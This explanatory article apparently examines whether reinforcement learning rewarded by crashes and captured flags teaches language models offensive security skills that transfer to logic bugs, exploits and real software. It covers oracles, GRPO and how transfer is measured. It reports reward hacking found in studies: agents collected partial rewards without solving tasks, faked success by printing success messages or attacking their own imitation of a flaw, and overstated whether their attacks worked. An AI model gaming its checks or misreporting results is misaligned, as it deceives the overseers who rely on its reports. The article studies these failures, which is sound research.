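# Does security training rewarded by execution generalize beyond the bugs it was trained on?

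## How models are trained on crashes and flags, and four ways the skill could carry over

Execution-rewarded training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a computer runs a language model's output and the result determines the reward. In security training, the model attacks a piece of software and earns the reward if it crashes the program in the intended way or recovers a secret string, called a flag, that an exercise's designers placed behind a flaw. Because no person has to grade the attempts, they are easy to collect in bulk. By 2026, developers were using the method to train general-purpose models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a training run that included practice on real software vulnerabilities alongside coding, office work and visual design.

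Crashes and flags cover only part of what an attacker does. Many serious flaws never cause a crash, and a crash alone gives an attacker little. Only experiments can show whether training on crashes and flags also makes a model better at the rest. The answer matters outside the laboratory because some developers publish model weights, training environments and methods, and anyone who repeats the training gets whatever skill comes with it, including skill that nobody meant to teach.

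### Flaws that crash and flaws that don't

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. Suppose a C program sets aside 16 bytes for a visitor's name and copies in whatever the visitor types without checking the length. A 40-character name overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program may keep something unrelated, such as the visitor's account number. This is a buffer overflow. C and C++ are prone to such errors because programmers manage memory by hand and the languages run no automatic checks. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) gives this as the reason these languages account for so many documented vulnerabilities.

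A logic bug makes a program break its own intended rules while still running normally. For example, a library's website might let staff waive fines with a button that appears only on staff screens. If the server doesn't check who sent the request, any borrower who knows the page's address can waive their own fine. The missing check doesn't cause a crash or corrupt memory.

Security researchers sort flaws into numbered types, or bug classes, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The overflowing name is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), and the library's fault is a missing authorization (CWE-862). Both are common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier, and out-of-bounds write fifth, down from second. The same list counts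 twelve out-of-bounds writes and no missing authorizations in a catalogue of flaws with known real-world attacks, so the ranking alone does not show which is worse.

### Where the crashes and flags come from

An overflow does not always crash the program, because the stray bytes may land somewhere harmless. A sanitizer is instrumentation that stops a program and reports the error when the program misuses memory or has undefined behaviour, even if the error would not have caused a crash. The best known is AddressSanitizer, which adds checks when the program is compiled and a supporting library when it runs. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, it catches reads and writes outside a block of memory, uses of memory that the program has already released, and attempts to release the same memory twice, but it makes the program run about half as fast. MemorySanitizer detects reads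 of memory that the program never filled, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects errors such as integer overflow. A sanitizer's report gives the type of error and its place in the code, so it can serve as a training label without human annotation.

The bugs come largely from fuzzing, which means feeding a program many machine-generated inputs until something breaks. A small program called a fuzz harness passes the inputs to the code under test. An agent harness, by contrast, is the software that gives a language model its tools, prompts and working loop. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that the service has found tens of thousands of bugs, with almost no false alarms. Xiaomi's team chose vulnerability reproduction as its security task partly because this supply of bugs is far larger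 than the supply for any other kind of security exercise.

The stock of bugs consists mostly of memory errors in C and C++, and a model trained on it is skewed the same way. Fuzzing can also find correctness and logic bugs, such as an arithmetic error in the encryption library OpenSSL (Google, 2017), but someone first has to write a check that makes the program fail visibly when its answer is wrong.

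When a model works on one of these bugs, it produces a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that shows the flaw can be triggered. CyberGym, a benchmark built from such bugs, contains 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects. In its usual setting, the model gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must construct an input that reproduces a particular sanitizer crash. An exploit goes further than a PoC and turns the flaw into a gain for the attacker, such as control of the program. Typing any 40 characters into the name field proves the overflow, but exploiting it means choosing the surplus characters so that they change the account number to a useful one, which is considerably harder.

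Flags come from capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, which people have long used to learn and test security skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites, taking compiled programs apart and searching disk images. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTF-Dojo, a training environment built from 658 public challenges, of which 228 concern cryptography, 163 the exploitation of compiled programs and only 21 the web. The environment checks an answer by comparing the submitted string with a stored fingerprint of the flag, or with a flag that it generated for that run. A flag can sit behind any sort of flaw, including a missing permission check, so CTF training covers flaws that no sanitizer would report. But a CTF player knows from the start that a solution exists.

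### One training step

Suppose a model is given the source code of an image library and a sentence saying that its parser has a heap buffer overflow (the heap is the memory a program requests as it runs). The model makes eight separate attempts. In each, it reads files, runs commands, builds an input and submits it. An automatic check, called an oracle, decides whether the attempt succeeded. It runs the library on the input and returns 1 if the intended crash occurs and 0 if not. Two of the eight attempts succeed.

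The most common way to turn these marks into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to have gone. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = reward − group mean

With two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failed one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed ones less likely. Every token (word or fragment of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model ran nine pointless commands before a useful one in a successful attempt, all ten become more likely. The effect on the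 pointless commands averages out only over many groups.

The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Here the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so this task doesn't change the parameters. The rewards don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Eight successes also leave every advantage at 0, since 1 − 1 = 0. Such groups are common when tasks are hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance that all eight attempts have the same result as p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. That chance is about 10% at a success rate of 25%, 66% at 5%, and 92% at 1%.

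Developers have several ways around this. Xiaomi's team makes sixteen attempts per task, which brings the 66% down to 44%, and filters out groups that all pass or all fail. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Mastermind*, trained a model to write plans for reproducing CyberGym crashes. They found success alone too rare a signal, so they gave partial credit for milestones such as locating the vulnerable code or triggering the wrong crash, with the largest reward for triggering the right one. Partial credit can also mislead training. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, gave a small model a full point for the correct flag and smaller rewards for tidy formatting and for code that ran without error. On the hard challenges, correct flags were so rare that the model learned to collect only the smaller rewards, and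 the team ended up training on easy challenges only.

So the reward strengthens what a model can already do some of the time. The model learns nothing from a task it never solves until practice on other tasks lets it solve that one occasionally. This kind of training can therefore progress to harder problems only if some skill carries over from task to task.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much those occasional successes count. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends dropping the division because it gives extra weight to tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group split seven to one, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. The division does have this effect on individual attempts, but its effect on the whole update is milder. Bay and Yearick prove that, with the division, the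 update for a task equals the contrast between its successful and failed attempts multiplied by the standard deviation, which is √(k(8 − k))/8 for k successes in eight. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the standard deviation.

| Successes in eight | Advantage of a success / a failure, no division | Advantage of a success / a failure, with division | Multiplier on the update, no division / with division |
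|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.11 / 0.33 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0.19 / 0.43 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 / 0 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier under either rule. A task with one success in eight gets 66% of that multiplier with the division and 44% without it. The difference matters for security training, where the interesting tasks tend to be the ones a model rarely solves, but it has no effect on tasks the model never solves.

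### Practice and imitation

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from a simpler procedure, execution-filtered fine-tuning. Developers record a model's attempts, keep only those that succeeded when executed, and train a model to reproduce them as it would any other text. For CTF-Dojo, for example, Zhuo and colleagues had two existing models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, attack capture-the-flag challenges, and collected 1,006 recordings that ended with a captured flag. They kept at most two per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, and dropped overlong recordings. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on the remaining 486 recordings, which covered 274 challenges.

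In the example of eight attempts, filtering would keep the two successes for the trained model to copy and discard the six failures, so the model would not learn to avoid what went wrong. The recordings are also fixed in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps making new attempts as it improves and learns from its latest mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* compared these methods on a small mathematics model. Copying its own fresh successes worked better than copying successes recorded at the start, with the gap appearing late in training, and GRPO beat both. However, the GRPO runs took their rewards from a learned scoring model, so their advantage can't be attributed to penalising failures alone.

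The source of the recordings matters a good deal when judging transfer. The Qwen3 models trained on CTF-Dojo learned from other models' work. Some of that work was produced with hints from published solutions, though the researchers removed those hints before training. If a model trained this way improves on a new kind of task, it may have picked up a more capable model's general habits, such as how to use a debugger or when to abandon an idea. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence about what a model would learn from its own trial and error.

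Both procedures judge an attempt by how it ended. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises this concern about CTF-Dojo, which accepts a recording as training data if the agent got the flag, without anyone checking how. A third procedure, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fits neither category. One language model plays the hacker and another invents the computer's responses, with a published solution at hand. No program runs, so gains from this training cannot count as evidence about execution.

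### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer here means that a model does better than it did before security training on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. The question of how far security training transfers has four parts, which can have different answers.

The skill could carry over to other bug classes. A model trained on buffer overflows might then face a use-after-free, a closely related bug that the same sanitizer catches, or the library's missing permission check, which is unrelated. The skill could also carry over to unseen code and systems, such as a project outside the training set, a different programming language or operating system, or an unfamiliar agent harness. Xiaomi's team varied the harness during training because they worried that a model might otherwise tie its methods to one set of tools.

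The third kind of transfer is to other offensive skills. The flaw may be of a familiar type in familiar code, but the model now has to build a working exploit or get through a cyber range, an emulated network where it must chain several attack steps. The fourth is transfer to real targets, where the model looks for undiscovered flaws in software that people actually use. It gets no description of the bug and no guarantee that one exists, and often there is no oracle to confirm a success.

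A model could manage one of these and fail another. One trained on crashes in image and font libraries may find an overflow within minutes in an audio decoder it has never seen, because trusting a length field read from a file is the same mistake in any format. The same model may miss the flaw in the lending library's web page for waiving fines, since nothing there resembles the errors that earned it rewards. A model trained on small web exercises might learn to check who is allowed to do what and spot types of permission errors it never practised on, yet still be unable to navigate a million lines of unfamiliar Java.

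The same goes for the other two. A model could reproduce any crash described to it and still be unable to turn one into control of the program. Or it could write excellent exploits for known bugs but be of little use against live software, because every task in its training contained a flaw and it never had to conclude that there was nothing to find. Success on real targets does not require the other kinds of transfer either. A model that can only find overflows in C code is already dangerous, or useful, wherever people still run C code with undiscovered overflows.

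## What the reward can and cannot check

Execution-rewarded training reinforces whatever the oracle accepts, so the choice of oracle largely determines what a model learns to do. For crashes, the oracle has to confirm that the program misused memory and that the misuce came from the flaw in the task rather than another one nearby.

Sanitizers settle the first point very well. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI developer Anthropic, call AddressSanitizer a "perfect crash oracle". They sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and every one proved genuine. The second point is harder to settle. Developers have tried four kinds of check, and each produces different errors.

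### Four checks on a crash

The simplest oracle accepts any crash. This works badly in large C and C++ projects, which, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, have dozens of reachable ways to crash. In the talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026), a Carnegie Mellon professor who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, reports that models keep returning to the easiest bug and stop improving. Under GRPO, a task provides no further training signal once every attempt in the group triggers the same easy crash.

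Programs with exactly one bug would avoid the problem, but they are hard to make. Brumley says that DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent $60 million designing a contest for automated hacking systems, and that half of the contest's hand-made programs still contained flaws the designers didn't know about. Brumley's solution is to ask for every bug in a program and credit each one once. The grader tells bugs apart by their stack traces, the lists of function calls in progress when a program stops. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) instead accepts any crash that the model can also repair, then tests separately whether the repair stops the intended crash.

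A stricter oracle runs the input on versions of the program from before and after the developers patched the flaw. *CyberGym* (2025) requires a sanitizer crash on the old version and none on the new one. The reasoning is that if the patch stops the crash, the crash came from the flaw that the patch repairs. This reasoning fails if the two versions differ by more than one repair, or if the patch is incomplete.

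Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, counted both kinds of failure. They had the model GLM-5.3 attempt every CyberGym task and then traced the causes of its crashes. Of 1,286 inputs that passed the two-version check, 89 (6.9%) triggered a flaw other than the intended one. In one task about a table parser in the font library HarfBuzz, the model's input crashed a different parser and passed because that parser had also been fixed between the two versions.

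Another 149 inputs crashed both versions and so failed the check, although 20 of them had triggered the intended flaw. In one case, the patch to a camera-image library added a missing check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. A language model made most of the harder judgements in this study, and nobody has validated them independently, so the counts are estimates.

Xiaomi's team considered errors of a few per cent unacceptable in a reward, though they may be tolerable in a benchmark. Their oracle accepts a new crash if its error type and the topmost function from the project's own code in its stack trace match those in the original sanitizer report. The check only compares text, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. The task description comes from the same report and names the error type and the function, so it specifies exactly what crash the model should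 produce.

However, the match identifies a symptom, and one flaw can have several. In one task that Ding and Wu describe, a program kept using a pointer to memory it had already moved. The original input and the model's input both triggered this flaw but crashed the program in different functions. Of the 1,187 inputs that passed the two-version check and hit the intended flaw, 405 (34%) did not fully match the original report on error type and the top three functions. Xiaomi's rule would reject fewer because it compares only one function, especially as its model is given the target function.

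People who count fuzzing bugs have long had this problem. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) grouped crashes in a small tool, cxxfilt, by the top three functions in their stack traces, and found that this method would have overstated the number of bugs about a hundredfold. *FirmReBugger* (2026) shows that in firmware, a difference in timing alone can give one bug two stack traces. Comparing fewer functions reduces this overcounting but makes undercounting more likely, because separate bugs in the same function then look identical.

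The remaining option is to use a language model as the judge. It can trace a crash to its cause, which comparing text cannot do. But Xiaomi's team found that a model judge gave different verdicts on the same input across runs, and Brumley found that models asked about hacking attempts nearly always report success. *Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents said their own web attacks had worked, they were right 42% of the time in an elaborate system that explored many hypotheses and 19% of the time in a simple one. A separate judge that had not made the attempt might do better, but its verdicts would still have to be consistent.

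The three automatic rules give different results for the image library from the earlier example. Each row of the table describes an input that crashes the unpatched library.

| What the input does | Any crash | Crash before the patch only | Same error type and top function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers the intended overflow, with a crash in the reported function | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Triggers the intended overflow, with a crash in another function | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, wrongly |
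| Reaches the reported function by a route that the patch left open | Accepts | Rejects, wrongly | Accepts |
| Triggers a different bug elsewhere, which someone fixed between the two versions | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly | Rejects |
| Triggers a different, unfixed bug of the same type in the same function | Accepts, wrongly | Rejects | Accepts, wrongly |

In training, a wrong verdict distorts what the model learns as well as its score. Suppose two of eight attempts trigger the intended flaw but the oracle rejects one of them. The group mean falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −0.125, the same as the six real failures, so training makes a correct approach less likely. Random errors would partly cancel out over many tasks, but an incomplete patch makes the oracle reject the same route every time. A wrong acceptance rewards the wrong behaviour just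 as consistently, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows that optimisation tends to find such gaps.

### Why logic bugs have no common symptom

All these checks start from a crash, which is useful because the rule behind it applies to every program. No C program is meant to write past the end of its own memory, whatever its purpose. One sanitizer can therefore check thousands of projects without any information about what they are for.

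Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, sort flaws by how much their rules depend on the application. Memory and thread errors break rules of the language and its runtime. Flaws such as command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a system command, misuse a component that many applications share, such as a database, a file system or a command shell. Business-logic flaws break a rule that exists only in one application's policy about its users, data and procedures, so each step the application takes could be correct in some other program.

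Yang and colleagues describe a missing permission check that shows the difficulty. It was in Graylog, a program for managing system logs, where users could create access tokens, which are strings that let a script act on their behalf. An ordinary user was supposed to create tokens only for their own account, but the server checked only whether the user could create tokens, not whose account the token was for. By putting an administrator's ID in the request, the user got a token with the administrator's powers. The server sent the same success message it sends for a legitimate request, and the request was an attack only because an ordinary user was asking for a token for someone else's account.

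Pricing errors are even harder to identify. Suppose an online shop accepts a 20% discount code twice on one order, so a customer pays $64 (100 × 0.8 × 0.8) for $100 worth of goods instead of $80. The arithmetic is right, the payment clears and the records are consistent. Some shops deliberately let customers combine discounts. The same program can therefore be faulty in one shop and correct in another, and inspecting it as it runs cannot reveal which without the shop's policy.

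A general-purpose tool can detect some race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the timing of events, such as two threads changing the same piece of memory without coordinating. Detecting other races requires a rule specific to the application. Suppose two $50 purchases on a $50 gift card arrive at the same moment. Each request reads the balance, finds enough money and approves the sale, and then each sets the balance to zero. Every database operation is valid, but the shop has sold $100 of goods for $50. The rule needed to detect this is that total spending can't exceed the card's value. The attack may also work on one run and fail on the next, so even a correct oracle would give a noisy reward.

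Developers who train models to fix ordinary bugs can use a failing test as the reward signal. This seldom works for security flaws because, as Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberForge*, code with such a flaw normally passes all of the project's existing tests, which is how the flaw reached users.

### Substitutes for a crash

Logic bugs can still have oracles, but people have to build them. One method is to plant a secret where the attacker shouldn't be able to read it. In the earlier lending library example, the builder could put a random string in a record that only staff may open. If a borrower's account retrieves the string, the permission boundary has failed. Capture-the-flag exercises use the same idea.

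Oke and colleagues extend the check to eight effects on a web application. Besides planted files and database values, their oracle checks whether a protected record has changed, whether a login token is valid, whether an administrator's page has opened and whether the target has connected back to the attacker. The agent runs on a separate machine and has no direct route to the program that listens for these connections, so it can't fake a connection. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of exploitation without source code, adds a manual audit to confirm that each secret came from a real exploit and not from the agent's access to the test environment.

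Effects like these can be reused across applications, but Oke and colleagues call the oracle "mechanism blind" because it accepts any flaw that produces the effect. The any-crash rule has the same weakness. When the task concerns one known flaw, Oke and colleagues add a second check on the request that triggered it. The oracle also misses harm that leaves no trace on the server, such as harm from cross-site scripting, where the attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. *RECEIPT* (2026) offers a checker for cross-site scripting only.

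A planted secret doesn't help when an attack changes data instead of reading it, as when a borrower waives a fine. An oracle can instead compare the application's state before and after the attack and look for a forbidden change. Yang and colleagues specified who must not be able to do what for each of the 132 flaws in their benchmark, AnonVul, and placed hidden recorders where a violation would be visible. The Graylog oracle, for example, reports success only if a user without permission creates a working token for somebody else. The team confirmed that each oracle reported success when a known attack ran on the vulnerable version, but not before the attack or when the same attack ran on the patched version. They also reviewed every recorded attempt by the models and found no wrong verdicts.

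An AnonVul oracle is precise, but it detects only its target flaw. During one task, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in the code-hosting program Gitea and got no credit because none was the target. Comparing states also misses actions taken in the wrong order. *AgenTest* (2026), which tests language-model agents against business rules, found that in about 60% of the runs with a bug, the final state alone did not reveal it. For example, an agent that issues a refund before checking the customer's identity may leave the same records as one that checks first.

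Injection and path traversal (using a file name such as "../../secret" to reach files outside a permitted folder) allow more general detectors, because the dangerous operation is the same in many programs. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) used one test for each class of vulnerability in Java programs. A command injection exploit had to create a particular file, a path traversal exploit had to read a file outside the permitted folder, and an SQL injection exploit, which inserts instructions into a database query, had to cause a database error containing a chosen word. One such detector can cover many projects, but only for flaws in how programs use shared components, so it wouldn't detect a missing permission check or a discount used twice.

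Even these checks often failed when the attacking model controlled the evidence. In the same study, the model wrote a program that attacked the target and then reported whether the attack had worked. Across 338 runs, 116 attacks passed the initial checks, but only 65 of them reached the vulnerable code. Some of the other programs attacked their own imitation of the flaw. Others created the expected file through legitimate calls, or printed the success message regardless of the result. An oracle for training has to observe the target from a place where the attacking model cannot interfere, which Oke and colleagues achieve by using separate machines.

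Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, come closest to giving logic bugs a common symptom. If an attacker deposits 10 coins and a faulty contract pays back 20, the attacker gains 10, and we can measure that gain without knowing the contract's purpose. But profit is an imperfect sign of a bug, because an honest trader can profit from a price difference between two exchanges, and a flaw that freezes everyone's money leaves the attacker no richer. *LogicScan* (Liu and Li, 2026) instead uses established contracts as a guide to the rules a new contract should enforce, and looks for missing rules.

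Comparison with a reference implementation relies on the same idea. Two programs that do the same job receive the same input, and a difference in their outputs suggests that at least one is wrong. This works well for encryption libraries and parsers for standard file formats, which often have several independent implementations. It doesn't detect a mistake that both programs share, and it raises false alarms where the standard permits more than one answer. Most business applications have no second implementation. The closest substitute is a patched version of the same application, which exists only after someone has found the bug.

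Some of these checks take more work to set up than others. Xiaomi's single matching rule works for all the fuzzing bugs. Brumley says that Bugcrowd supplies some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, built from newly discovered flaws in open-source software. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, started with 154 candidates and lost 22, either because the software needed licensed components or because the public record was too thin. Human reviewers checked the specification for each of the remaining 132 against the original advisory, the patch and the code. Oke and colleagues assembled 25 web applications, each of which has to run in full with its own planted data.

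Building these environments will probably get easier, since language models already do much of the work. Yang and colleagues used two Claude models to sort candidates and build the environments. It is less clear how far models can take over deciding what an application should forbid, because an error there produces an oracle that rewards the wrong thing.

Developers can also reward a model without executing code. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that reads code and reports whether it is vulnerable. The reward depends on how well the report matches a reference answer on the verdict, the class of flaw and the supporting evidence in a map of the code. The flaw does not need to produce a symptom, but the reference answers come partly from another model, so the reward is limited by that model's judgement. It also does not test whether an attack would work.

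### Whether the lack of an oracle limits the skill

There is good evidence that logic bugs are hard to reward, at least in the sense that rewarding them takes a lot of resources. This does not imply that a model trained on crashes will be bad at finding them, although it may be.

An oracle determines which attempts earn a reward, but the skills used in a successful attempt may also be useful elsewhere. To crash the image library, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the programmer assumed, trace where an attacker's data can go and test its guesses. Looking for the missing check on library fines involves much the same work. GRPO reinforces every step of a successful attempt, so it could strengthen these general habits along with the specific knowledge that length fields are often wrong.

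Models may gain abilities beyond what an oracle can confirm. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including ways for strangers to make themselves administrators, although the team had no near-perfect way to validate such findings. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these skills and credits general progress in coding and reasoning, so the result doesn't show what training on crashes contributes. Lbath and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful repairs of flaws they inserted into C and C++ projects and confirmed by execution. The models also got better at repairing flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, which were absent from the training data. A 12-billion-parameter model's score on the strict version of the test in these languages rose from 3.9% to 12.8% with the stronger of two teacher models. However, this is evidence about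 learning repair by imitation, and the oracle accepted some effects other than crashes.

The best reason to doubt that crash training will generalize to logic bugs is that the forbidden act is always the same, so a model never has to work out who should be allowed to do what. Current agents most often fail at this step on logic bugs. Of the 1,353 failed attempts that Yang and colleagues examined, the largest group, 35%, had not identified the relevant rule. In the Gitea task, GPT-5.4 missed the rule that a collaborator with read-only access shouldn't be able to obtain an unpublished release. Crash training might even make a model worse at finding logic bugs, if the model learns to abandon a lead whenever the sanitizer reports nothing.

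Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger, and the shortage of oracles hinders testing much less than training. A set of 132 hand-built tasks is far smaller than the supply of fuzzing bugs, but it is enough for a useful comparison of the same model before and after crash training. At a success rate of around 20%, the standard error of a score on 132 tasks is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gain of ten points or more would probably be detectable.

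## What would count as evidence of transfer

A ten-point gain on 132 tasks is evidence of transfer only if the security training caused it. The best way to rule out other causes is to test the same model just before and just after the training. Comparing it with another developer's model would mix the effect of the training with the effects of differences in size, data and prompting. Muzsai and colleagues, for example, tuned their prompts for a model with 8 billion parameters and found that this put larger models of the same family at a disadvantage.

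Both tests need the same agent harness and the same budget of attempts, tokens and tool calls. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.9⁸), so a few extra attempts can look like a large gain in skill.

The test tasks must also involve a type of bug that was absent from training, not just new examples of a trained type. If the test uses missing permission checks, someone has to confirm that the training set contains none, which is laborious for a mixed collection such as capture-the-flag exercises.

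Leaked solutions can also distort measurements of transfer. People publish write-ups of most public exercises, and a model may have been trained on them before its security training or find them online during the test. A leak that helps the model equally before and after security training leaves less room for a real gain to show. Security training might also make the model better at recalling or looking up answers, which could be mistaken for transfer. To reduce these problems, researchers can use tasks newer than the model's training data, cut off internet access or generate a new random flag for each run. They also need to check whether the training and test sets overlap, since public benchmarks often draw on the same projects.

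Finally, the result needs error bars. The standard error of 3.5 points given earlier applies to one score, and the difference between two scores is less certain. If a model scored 20% on one set of 132 tasks and 30% on another, the difference would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, which makes a ten-point gain only borderline evidence. Using the same tasks both times is more precise, because only the tasks whose result changes add to the uncertainty. If the model gains b tasks and loses c out of n, then

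standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 20 tasks gained and 7 lost out of 132, the net gain is 9.8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, so careful researchers repeat the training as well as the test.

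### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the gain on the untrained kind of task divided by the gain on the trained kind. If training raises a model's score from 40% to 60% on crashes and from 10% to 15% on permission flaws, the ratio is 5/20 = 0.25. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and a ratio of 1 means both scores rose by the same number of points.

Equal gains in points don't imply equal gains in skill, however. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success by four on every task, whatever its kind. The skill then carries over completely. If the trained tasks start at 50%, they rise to 80%, a gain of 30 points. The ratio depends on where the untrained tasks start:

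| Untrained tasks before | Untrained tasks after | Gain in points | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 17% | 12 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 0.24 |

Full transfer can look like almost none when the untrained tasks are so hard that even a much better model fails them, or so easy that the model has little left to gain. The best remedy is to choose untrained tasks that the model solves about as often as the trained ones before training begins. The ratio of untrained to trained gain is also unstable when the gain on trained tasks is small. A gain of two points on trained tasks and three on untrained tasks gives a ratio of 1.5, though both gains may be noise. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the scores on both sets of tasks before and after training.

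### Random-Crypto

Muzsai and colleagues' June 2025 experiment is a good worked example because it reports both numbers in the ratio and tracks each part of the reward separately. It is far smaller than, for example, OpenAI's training of its open-weight model gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges.

Their dataset, Random-Crypto, generates cryptography challenges from 50 templates, ranging from Caesar ciphers to digital signatures that reuse a number meant to be used once. A program picks the keys and a random flag, and a language model adds a one-line story. The team generated 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for about 250 GRPO steps on easy challenges only. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of four challenges, for a total of about 8,000 attempts. It could run Python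 code up to four times per attempt.

The reward had four parts: 1.0 for the correct flag, 0.5 for code that ran without error, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. An attempt could earn 0.8 of a possible 1.8 points without finding the flag. The team also deducted points when the model made up a tool's output or a flag.

They trained one version of the model without hints, one with hints in the task descriptions, and one with hints for the first 130 steps only. They measured performance on the trained kind of task with the Random-Crypto test set, whose challenges are new but come from the same templates as the training challenges. They measured transfer with picoCTF, a public set of 120 exercises in six categories, including web attacks, forensics and the exploitation of compiled programs. The table gives pass@8, the share of tasks that a model solved at least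 once in eight attempts, with the gain in brackets.

| Training | Random-Crypto | picoCTF | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 0.88 (+0.78) | 0.08 (+0.01) | 0.01 / 0.78 = 0.01 |
| With hints | 0.90 (+0.80) | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.11 / 0.80 = 0.14 |
| Hints at first, then none | 0.90 (+0.80) | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.11 / 0.80 = 0.14 |

So almost none of the gain from training without hints carried over, compared with about a seventh of the gain from training with them. Muzsai and colleagues recommend training without hints because that version solved Random-Crypto challenges more consistently. It solved 24% of them in at least five of eight attempts, against 14% for the others. But their results suggest that training with hints is better for transfer.

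These ratios are less reliable than they look, partly because the baselines conflict. The gains in the table imply that the untrained model scored 0.10 on Random-Crypto and 0.07 on picoCTF, but the paper's text gives 0.35 and 0.10. The text also describes the trained scores as results on the easy challenges, while the implied Random-Crypto baseline of 0.10 matches the untrained model's score on all 50 challenges. If the trained models faced only the easy challenges, the comparison exaggerates their gain. With the baselines from the text, the ratio with hints is almost unchanged at 0.08/0.55 = 0.15, and the ratio without hints is slightly negative. But the gain on picoCTF with hints falls from about 2.6 standard errors to 1.8, if we treat the two scores as independent.

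A larger problem is that 95 of the 120 picoCTF tasks came with files, such as compiled programs, images and recordings of network traffic, that the agent could not process efficiently. If it solved none of these, its score could not exceed 25/120 = 0.21, and the models trained with hints had nearly reached that limit. On that assumption, the gain on the other 25 tasks would be about 13 tasks, or 53 points, and the ratio would be 0.66 instead of 0.14. But cryptography is one of picoCTF's categories, and puzzles without files are often ciphers. Much of the gain may therefore have come from new tasks of the kind used in training, which wouldn't be transfer to another kind. A breakdown by category would settle this, but the published score combines all six categories.

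The team also tested the models on 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. Only the model trained with hints that were later removed improved, from 0.04 to 0.19. Even 0.19 is well below chance, since blind guessing among eight options with one right answer would succeed at least once in eight attempts about 66% of the time. Something other than a lack of cryptographic knowledge, perhaps the unfamiliar answer format, probably lowered all the models' scores, so the improvement is weak evidence of greater cryptographic skill.

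### Better habits, better odds or new skill

Even a clean gain has several possible explanations. The model may have learned to use its tools and give answers in the expected form. It may have become more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. Or it may have learned to solve tasks it previously could not.

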